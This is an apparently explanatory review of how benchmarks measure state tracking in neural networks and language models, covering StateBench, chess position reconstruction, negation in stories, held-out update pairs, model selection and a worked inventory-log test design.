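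These are also each model's best results across six wordings of the same problem. One looks like computer code, and four describe spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, or coloured status lights. The sixth imitates RULER, a 2024 test of long prompts, by hiding sentences about "special magic numbers" in an essay. The models did much better with the RULER wording than with the spreadsheet wording. On r-trivial problems, small models were nearly perfect with the RULER wording and close to chance with spreadsheets.

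The update rule is the same in both, so a model that had learned to apply it to any description would score the same on both. A researcher could report saturation after testing only the RULER wording, or report that the model can't track state after testing only spreadsheets. The best score across six wordings gives a fair idea of what a model can do under favourable conditions, but a user who works with spreadsheets will see worse performance.

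### Frontier models on StateBench

Four commercial models released in September 2026 also took the test: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final state instead of choosing it. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general finite problems, their performance fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

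This is roughly 400 to 2,500 assignments, based on the benchmark's median prompt, though the number depends heavily on the wording. A Gated DeltaNet with 275 million parameters stayed accurate on swaps over about 2,500 assignments after training on them. The comparison is loose because the commercial models had no such training.

The models' failures begin one level below the theoretical boundary for transformers, which is between soluble and general finite problems. At that lower level, sensitivity jumps from 8% to about 75%. Problems at the two easier levels contain long stretches that a model can skip because they don't affect the answer.

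*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* does not state how much reasoning the four models could write before answering, or whether they could run code. Both matter a great deal at these lengths. If writing the values of eight variables takes 30 tokens, a model that records them after each of 2,500 assignments has to write 75,000 tokens. A limit on output could therefore produce the same collapse as an inability to track the variables. The result shows that these models, as tested, were unreliable on long sequences of simple updates, but it doesn't identify the cause, and newer models may do better.

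### The cup game with ten swaps

A test published a year earlier seems to show the opposite. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) concluded that GPT-4 and Llama 3 can track state. One of their tasks, HandSwap, is the cup game with different wording. One person holds an apple, another holds a banana, and a third holds nothing. They swap in pairs up to ten times, and the model has to say what one of them is holding. In another task, Lights, pressing a switch turns the lights in certain rooms on or off. The table shows accuracy after different numbers of updates.

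| Task | Model | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandSwap | Llama 3 70B | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| | Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| | GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Lights | Llama 3 70B | 96% | 90% | 88% | 68% |
| | Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| | GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time on HandSwap and half the time on Lights. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B does no better than guessing on HandSwap after about three swaps, but it stays above chance on Lights. The switches in Lights overwrite a value with a constant, so Lights is aperiodic, whereas swaps of three objects belong to the soluble level. Both results therefore fit StateBench's ordering, even though the sequences here are hundreds of times shorter.

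GPT-4o's scores are saturated and are weak evidence of how it performs on long sequences. Each score comes from 50 episodes. If a model gets all 50 right after ten updates, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy extends down to 93%, or about one error per 135 updates. At that rate, half of all sequences would contain an error within about 95 updates. The positive result over ten swaps is therefore compatible with the negative one over hundreds of assignments.

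Some of the questions were also easier than they looked. In another task, people in a line swapped places, and the models had to say where one person stood relative to another. Accuracy did not fall when Rezaee and colleagues raised the number of people from three to five, apparently because more of the questions were about two people whose relative position was the same as at the start. The models did even better in a variant where people moved a given number of steps instead of swapping. They added up all of one person's moves out of sequence, which is valid when order doesn't matter but would not work for swaps.

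### Everyday stories

In *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation*, Sar, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on stories from 12 settings, such as offices, hospitals and restaurants. People in the stories pick up objects, pass them on and move about, and some sentences report that an action did not happen. The easiest of the five levels has two people and three to five actions. The hardest has up to eight people and ten objects, 12 to 25 actions, a ten-by-ten grid, and negation in about 40% of the actions.

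GPT-4o scored highest of the models overall, at 59.3%. Its accuracy fell from 78.4% at the easiest level, which has five actions or fewer, to 34.7% at the hardest, while people's accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 86.7%. GPT-4o was nearly perfect over ten swaps in Rezaee and colleagues' test, but that test used different stories and offered only two or three possible answers. This benchmark also includes questions that require counting and exact coordinates. GPT-4o got 71% of the true-or-false questions right and 43% of those about coordinates.

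Negation alone lowered GPT-4o's score from 72.4% to 49.3% on pairs of stories that differed only in whether they contained negated actions. A sentence such as "Emma does not place the book on the shelf" is the simplest possible update because it leaves the state unchanged. A model that treats it as an action may carry out the wrong update without error. Such mistakes come from translating a sentence into an update, a step that word problems in abstract algebra don't include.

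Sar and colleagues argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem and that language models need new forms of memory. Their evidence doesn't show this, because all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier and the larger ones in each family did better. The benchmark results are a good reason to test negation and mixed questions, but they don't measure how models from late 2026 perform.

### Reconstructing chess positions

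In chess, a researcher can ask a language model for the full position and check every part of it. *ChessQA* gives the model a position from a real game after at least 30 single moves, along with 1 to 15 further moves, and asks for the exact resulting position. GPT-5, with up to 32,000 tokens for written reasoning and no tools, correctly answered 97% of the questions in the category that includes this task. Only three of the category's eleven tasks involve applying moves. Each task has 100 questions, so even if all the errors were in those three, GPT-5 would have answered about 89% of their questions correctly.

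That is strong performance, but over a much shorter stretch than the full games of Chess-World-Model. *ChessQA* also supplies a correct position part of the way through, so models cannot carry an earlier mistake forward. *ChessArena* (2025) had models play "blindfold" and reconstruct the board. Models that answered without extended reasoning showed virtually no ability to do this. Those with extended reasoning tried, but only OpenAI's o3 reconstructed the board satisfactorily.

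Models can have trouble simply reading a position. When Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces to each prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list added no new information, because the prompt already gave the position in compact notation. A model that gives a wrong final position may therefore have misread the starting one.

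Scoring matters here, as it does for trained chess models. The PGN-to-FEN benchmark (Cooper, 2025) requires the exact final position after a sequence of moves. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) also have a model infer the position, but according to Walker and Lyons, they compare the legal moves in the inferred position with those in the true one. A misplaced pawn that blocks nothing lowers the score only a little under this method. That may suit someone who cares about play, but it is more lenient than requiring every square to be right.

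Some chess tests don't require state tracking. In *LLM Chess* (2025), a model can call one function that returns the current board and another that lists the legal moves, so it can play a whole game without remembering any earlier moves.

### Written reasoning and running code

A language model that answers immediately has to compute the final state within its layers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that, for stories in ordinary language, models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state step by step across the text or across layers. This works well when the answer depends on one or two earlier sentences, as in an aperiodic problem, but a long series of swaps requires the model to combine much more at once.

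Written reasoning changes the task, as it did in the chain-of-thought experiments on algebraic problems. The fixed number of layers no longer limits the model in the same way, since each written token gives it another pass through them. The test then measures whether the model applies single updates reliably, finds the right place in the input each time, and has room to finish. Errors can also accumulate in the written reasoning, as in the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues.

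Telling a model to answer directly does not always stop it from writing out its reasoning. In experiments by Rezaee and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers grew longer with the number of updates whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning (the correlation was 0.91 when it did and 0.85 when it did not). Its "direct" scores in the table therefore partly reflect written reasoning. An experimenter would have to limit the length of the answer to measure what happens inside the layers.

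How much reasoning helps depends on where the errors come from, and writing down each state helps little if the model updates it incorrectly. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's score on all of *ChessQA* rose from 44.0% to 79.3%, while its average answer grew from about 1,200 to 9,100 tokens. On the everyday stories, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score only from 54.2% to 58.1%, and explicitly telling it to leave the state unchanged after a negated action brought the score to 59.3%. In 21% of the failures with written reasoning, a model identified an action as negated and then updated the state anyway.

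Letting a model run code changes the task again. A short program can carry out StateBench's 64,000 assignments without an error, and *ChessQA*'s answers come from a standard chess library that a model with code execution might also use. The model then has to translate the problem into a program correctly, and once it has, the length of the sequence hardly matters. Translation is easy for a list of assignments and harder for a story in which somebody does not put a book on a shelf. Performance with tools may be the most relevant measure for someone choosing a software agent, but it shows almost nothing about whether the network itself can track state.

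Tools don't make every problem about states easy. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra twelve problems that require working backwards from a chess position, such as constructing a legal game of a given length that ends in that position. Without tools, the model failed to produce the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts. With code execution it failed in 18, an improvement that could be due to chance. A program can quickly check whether a proposed game leads to the right position, but there are far too many possible games to try them all. The low scores are evidence that the model has difficulty finding a suitable sequence of moves, which a model that tracked the board perfectly could also struggle to do.

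## How the design of a test decides what saturation hides

A test can miss state-tracking failures or pick up failures unrelated to state tracking, depending on its design. In Chess-World-Model, for example, the same networks looked nearly perfect on human games but much weaker on long random ones.

### What to withhold

The sequences in an ordinary held-out test are new, but their lengths, mix of updates and short patterns are familiar from training. A test designer who also withholds lengths has to choose whether those lengths fall inside the training range or beyond it. Wang (2023), in *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, trained recurrent models to copy or reverse strings of letters. In a preliminary experiment with training strings of 11 to 30 and 41 to 60 letters, models with attention handled the unseen lengths from 31 to 40 but not lengths above 60. Unseen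 lengths inside the training range are therefore a much easier test than lengths beyond it.

Tests can differ from the training data in ways other than length. *Tropical Attention* (2025), a paper on networks that learn algorithms, treats longer inputs, unfamiliar numbers and inputs altered by an attacker as complementary tests. For arithmetic, it considers success on unfamiliar numbers the clearest evidence that a model has learned a rule.

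A test builder can also withhold parts of the update rule from training. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply four operations to numbers modulo 31. The rule has 124 cases, one for each number and operation, and the researchers kept 16 of them out of training. The models made no errors on the 10,849 test sequences that avoided those cases. On the 21,919 sequences that included them, the models gave the wrong final number about 98% of the time, slightly more often than guessing would. The models would have scored perfectly on a held-out test from the training source, even though they had not learned 16 of the rule's 124 cases.

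However, the training data didn't determine the results of those 16 cases. Each could have any of 31 results, so about 7 × 10²³ complete tables fit the data, and only a model that recognized the arithmetic behind the cases could fill in the right one. The failures are evidence that the models stored individual cases, but not that they would lose track of a state whose update rule they had seen in full.

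### What to keep the same

When two tests differ in several ways, nobody can tell which difference lowered the score. Walker and Lyons therefore cut some of their random chess games to the lengths of human games. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) applies the same idea to an add-on that gives a language model the history of each changing value. It tests each system on the same 60 questions per benchmark in three versions: alone, with the add-on, and with general-purpose extra text of the same length and cost. The third version controls for the possibility that a longer prompt might help regardless of its content. With only 60 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points.

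### What to score

A strict score can also hide differences between models. Wang tested models trained on a harder copying task by having them write each string exactly 40 times. Every model scored 0% on whole sequences, but the best simple recurrent model got 96.2% of the symbols right, while no other type of recurrent model got more than 27%. The simple recurrent model had learned to keep repeating the string but not when to stop. Whole-sequence accuracy could not separate it from the others, just as it cannot separate models that all score at the top of the scale.

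Test results also depend on whether a model has to build on its own earlier answers. In another experiment with operations modulo 31, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a transformer on just 64 sequences. When given the correct previous numbers, the version that reused the same modules in every layer got 71% of single steps wrong, compared with 77% for the other version, and it did better with all ten random seeds. When the models had to continue from their own answers, both got about 97% of the final numbers wrong. The single-step score showed an improvement too small to affect the final result. With better models, the final result is the more sensitive measure. A third version, trained on 128 sequences, got 1.1% of single steps and 8.5% of final numbers wrong, about what independent errors over eight operations would give.

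### How to sample the inputs

Random inputs can make a test too easy. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) has networks decide whether a string follows a rule, such as "01 repeated any number of times". Random strings nearly always break this rule in an obvious way. A network that checked only the first ten symbols would wrongly accept one random string in 1,024. The paper therefore makes half of its negative examples by editing a valid string, usually in only a few places. If one randomly chosen symbol of a valid 40-symbol string is flipped, the same network would miss the error three times out of four.

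The table summarizes these choices. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026) withholds pairs of consecutive updates.

| Choice | What it can expose | What it can still hide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold whole sequences | memorized sequences | errors on rare updates and states | new human chess games |
| Withhold longer sequences | too few layers, slow drift | errors on rare updates | parity of 40 bits after training on up to 21 |
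| Withhold a way of choosing updates | shortcuts based on usual behavior | failures that need long sequences | random legal chess moves |
| Withhold pairs of consecutive updates | stored results for pairs | stored results for longer patterns | Lee's test |
| Withhold cases of the rule | whether a model infers a pattern behind the cases | how well it tracks state under a rule it knows | 16 of 124 cases modulo 31 |
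| Match the lengths | the effect of the choice of updates alone | failures that appear only later | random games cut to human lengths |
| Score each label | which part of the state is wrong | how rarely the whole state is right | 99.33% of labels but 72.93% of states in random chess |
| Score each full state | errors in any part of the state | whether errors cluster in a few sequences | exact-state accuracy in chess |
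| Score whole sequences | a single error anywhere | partial learning and repair | writing a string 40 times |
| Score only the last step | errors that persist | errors that cancel or get overwritten | final parity |
| Score each step from the true previous state | errors in single updates | how errors build up | 64 training sequences modulo 31 |
| Sample at random | typical errors | mistakes on near misses | random strings for "01 repeated" |
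| Sample near misses | incomplete checks | how often such cases arise | a valid string with one symbol changed |
| Let an adversary choose | the worst case | the typical error rate | opponents that provoke illegal chess moves |

### Keeping pairs of updates out of training

Lee's task is like the cup game with two separate rows of three cups. Each row has six arrangements, so there are 36 states, and the group is S₃ × S₃. Two of the four updates, a₀ and a₁, rearrange the first row, and the other two, a₂ and a₃, rearrange the second. Training sequences have eight updates and never contain a₀ directly followed by a₂, or a₂ directly followed by a₀. Lee generates random sequences and discards those containing either pair, which by calculation is about 56% of them. Every test sequence contains both pairs, and the model has to give the final state.

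Training never places a₀ and a₂ side by side, which prevents one way of succeeding by memory. A model that combines updates in rounds, as some transformers do, could store the combined result for each pair of neighbouring updates, but training covers only fourteen of the sixteen pairs. A model that applies each update to the current state is unaffected, because a₀ and a₂ both occur often in training. Unlike the missing cases in the arithmetic experiment, the missing pairs need not leave any part of the update rule undetermined.

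Lee's own model combines the updates into a continuous hidden state and outputs the state whose representation is nearest. Lee trained it on 200 sequences and tested it on 50 sequences at each of several lengths from 4,096 to 1,048,576 updates, with five random seeds. It got all 250 sequences right at every length, which puts its accuracy at each length above 98.5% with 95% confidence. If errors were independent and never repaired, the result at the longest length would put the error rate below one in 70 million updates. Establishing the same bound with eight-update sequences would require about 33 million of them without an error.

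Lee compared this model with a gated recurrent network, a state-space model and a model that ignores order. When these three models used a similar method of choosing the nearest state, they got between 2 and 15 of the 250 sequences right at the two longest lengths, where guessing would get about 7. These failures are weak evidence about the missing pairs, because all three models were also close to chance on a separate six-state task where order matters. They also had only 25 weight updates on the main task, from five passes through 200 sequences in batches of 40. With much more training, the simple nonlinear recurrent models in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* learned S₃ and tracked it for 1,000 steps. Lee's model was also trained on the effect of each update and the relations between updates, while the comparison models that used the similar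 method learned only from final states.

The shortest test was 512 times as long as the training sequences, so the tests changed both the length and the pairs at once. A clearer experiment would take a model that has mastered ordinary eight-update sequences and compare its accuracy on new sequences of that length with and without the missing pairs. There is some reason to expect a difference, because in the experiment by Zhang, Du and colleagues, an LSTM passed a held-out test but failed when sequences mixed inputs that had never occurred together in training.

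Lee describes the evidence as narrow. The split blocks only the most direct form of memorization, the task is artificial, S₃ × S₃ is a solvable group, and the comparison includes no transformers. The model works only if it picks the single nearest state at the end, and a softer version got none of the longest sequences right. In the main test, the two missing pairs act on different rows, so their order makes no difference. Lee therefore repeated the test with pairs from the same row, and the model again made no errors. It also made no errors in a preliminary test on S₅ with up to 65,536 updates, but Lee notes that the model's design may happen to suit that group. Others can't check this because Lee published the test but not the form of the hidden state or the main training code.

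### Which model validation selects

Training produces many candidate models, including checkpoints and runs with different settings, and developers usually keep the one with the best validation score. But if two candidates give the same answers on inputs from the training distribution, developers can't use in-distribution validation accuracy to pick the one that has learned the rule. Ahuja and Mansouri point out that when a very flexible class of models contains many perfect fits, there is no reason to assume the learning procedure picks one that generalizes.

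In Wang's main experiments, for example, the models trained on strings of 6 to 15 letters, and Wang kept the version of each model that did best on validation strings of the same lengths. The table gives the percentage of whole strings that models with attention got right.

| Task | Type of recurrent model | New strings, 6–15 letters | 1–5 and 16–30 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | simple | 99.97 | 25.52 |
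| Copy | GRU | 100.00 | 37.41 |
| Reverse | simple | 99.98 | 40.14 |
| Reverse | LSTM | 99.88 | 25.79 |
| Write twice | simple | 99.71 | 42.34 |
| Write twice | LSTM | 99.64 | 20.31 |

These are the best of three runs, chosen partly by their results on the unseen lengths, so typical results were probably lower. When models with attention fit the training set almost perfectly, their scores varied between runs by at most 0.12 points on familiar lengths, but by 1.6 to 10 points on unseen lengths. Wang suggested that choosing models by their scores on familiar lengths might explain why the two scores were so weakly related, but did not test this. Copying depends more on memory than on an update rule, but the selection problem is the same.

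In-distribution validation sometimes selects better models than a harder validation set does. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared ways of choosing models that had to handle new combinations of attributes. In-distribution validation usually worked better, although on average it fell about 9 points short of the best possible choice. The harder validation set contained only one new combination, which may have been too narrow a sample. The chess benchmark also offers some support for in-distribution validation, since validation loss ranked its largest models in the same order as random play did.

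Researchers have tried several compromises. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) adds examples from the harder test's distribution to the validation set but leaves the training set unchanged. *OoD-Bench* (2021) includes a validation set that resembles neither the training nor the test data. The paper on formal languages trains on strings of up to 40 symbols, tests on strings of up to 500, and uses two validation sets. Validation on strings of up to 40 symbols shows what a design learns without guidance about longer strings, and validation on strings of up to 80 shows whether it can learn the right solution at all. With the shorter strings, the paper reports the average of ten runs to avoid the noise from "the vagaries of model selection".

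Tuning on the harder test adds only modest statistical error, even with many runs to choose from. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* chose the best of 81 runs for each type of model, task and depth, ranking them by the longest sequences on which they were still at least 90% accurate. With 2,000 test sequences, Hoeffding's inequality puts one score within 3 points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, and all 81 scores at once within 4.5 points.

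Tuning is a bigger problem for conclusions about a model's design. The linear model with input-controlled gates tracked S₃ for 1,000 steps with the best of three seeds, but the published average and spread imply that the other two reached only 200. The simple nonlinear model reached 1,000 with every seed. A harder test is therefore still useful after tuning, as long as researchers report all the seeds and keep another kind of test for the final comparison.

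### Objections to out-of-distribution testing

Accuracy on held-out data from the training source is the right measure if the model will never see data from another source. If a program only has to reconstruct positions from human chess games, its errors on random games don't matter. But the source seldom stays fixed. An agent's own actions change which states come up, and customers and procedures change too, so errors that were rare can become common. Testing on the training source is therefore enough for a closed application whose inputs the developer keeps checking, but not for an agent that acts on its own earlier results.

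Random or adversarial inputs are a good way to find gaps in what a model has learned, but their error rates don't predict how often users will meet those gaps. That can be estimated by measuring the error rate for each kind of case and weighting it by how often the case occurs. Accuracy on random inputs shouldn't be treated as a measure of usefulness, since no driver, for example, makes random turns three quarters of the time. Some tests also mix state tracking with something else, such as playing strength in chess or the ability to read unfamiliar wording, so their results may not reflect state tracking alone.

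The third objection is that any fixed test will eventually saturate. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, both nonlinear models already reached the 1,000-step maximum on every task. Lee's test with a million updates was saturated when it appeared. Test builders can delay saturation by publishing a program that generates sequences instead of a fixed set, and by reporting the length at which accuracy falls below 90% instead of the accuracy at one length. Saturation at a million updates is also much stronger evidence of state tracking than saturation at eight. But longer sequences help only if length causes the failures. If a model fails on a kind of update it has never met, a test will reveal this only if its builder thinks to include that kind of update.

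### An example: tracking an inventory

Suppose a warehouse has eight bins, each with one product and a quantity. A log lists four types of transaction:

- *Receive* adds units to a bin.
- *Pick* removes units, but has no effect if the bin contains too few.
- *Count* replaces the recorded quantity with a new one.
- *Swap* exchanges the contents of two bins.

A model gets the starting contents and a log, and has to give all eight products and their quantities after each transaction. A short program can compute the right answers. The training data are 100,000 logs of 100 transactions each. Most transactions are receipts and successful picks, and only 2% of the logs contain a failed pick. A model that subtracts the requested units on every pick could get the other 98% right.

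The tests need several splits, all with 100 transactions per log unless stated otherwise.

| Split | Difference from training | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 10,000 logs |
| Even mix | all four types equally common | 1,000 logs |
| Near misses | two logs that differ in one quantity, so that a pick succeeds in one and fails in the other | 1,000 pairs |
| Missing pair | a swap directly followed by a pick from one of the same bins | 1,000 logs, each with a reordered copy |
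| Long | 10,000 transactions in the ordinary mix | 200 logs |
| Final | logs from a later quarter and a new mix of transactions | 2,000 logs |

For the missing-pair split, the builder removes every log with an adjacent swap and pick from the training data and the ordinary test. Swaps and picks remain common there, but always with another transaction between them. The reordered copy of a log moves a transaction about an unrelated bin between the swap and the pick, so both versions have the same length, transactions and final answer. A model might fail on 30 logs only in the version with the adjacent pair and on 10 only in the copy. If the order made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

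In the long split, receipts and picks should balance so quantities stay in the range seen in training. Otherwise, unfamiliar numbers could cause failures that look like lost state, as the move counters did in chess.

The main scores are exact-state accuracy and whole-log accuracy. Separate scores for products and quantities help locate the errors, as does the position of the first error in each log. Another run gives the model the correct contents before each transaction. If it still makes mistakes, it has a problem with the update rule, and if the mistakes disappear, it was losing track of the contents. For a language model, the builder should also repeat the tests with different wording.

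The number of logs each split needs depends on how small a difference between models the test must detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails on 1% of logs and another on 2%, a researcher needs about 2,300 logs per model. For failure rates of 10% and 15%, about 700 are enough, so the harder splits can be smaller. If a model makes no errors on the ordinary split, its error rate is probably below one in 330,000 transactions. The long split has only 200 logs, but a perfect score there would lower that bound to about one in 670,000, assuming independent errors.

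Each design needs at least five training runs with different seeds, and the report should include every run. Developers can choose models using the ordinary validation score and a separate even-mix validation set, but they should not look at the final split until they have chosen.

We can also use the results to estimate a model's error rate in other warehouses. Suppose a model gets 40% of logs wrong when they contain a failed pick and 0.1% wrong when they don't. In the original warehouse, where 2% of logs contain a failed pick, it gets 0.9% of all logs wrong. In a warehouse that often runs out of stock, where 30% of logs contain a failed pick, it gets 12% wrong.
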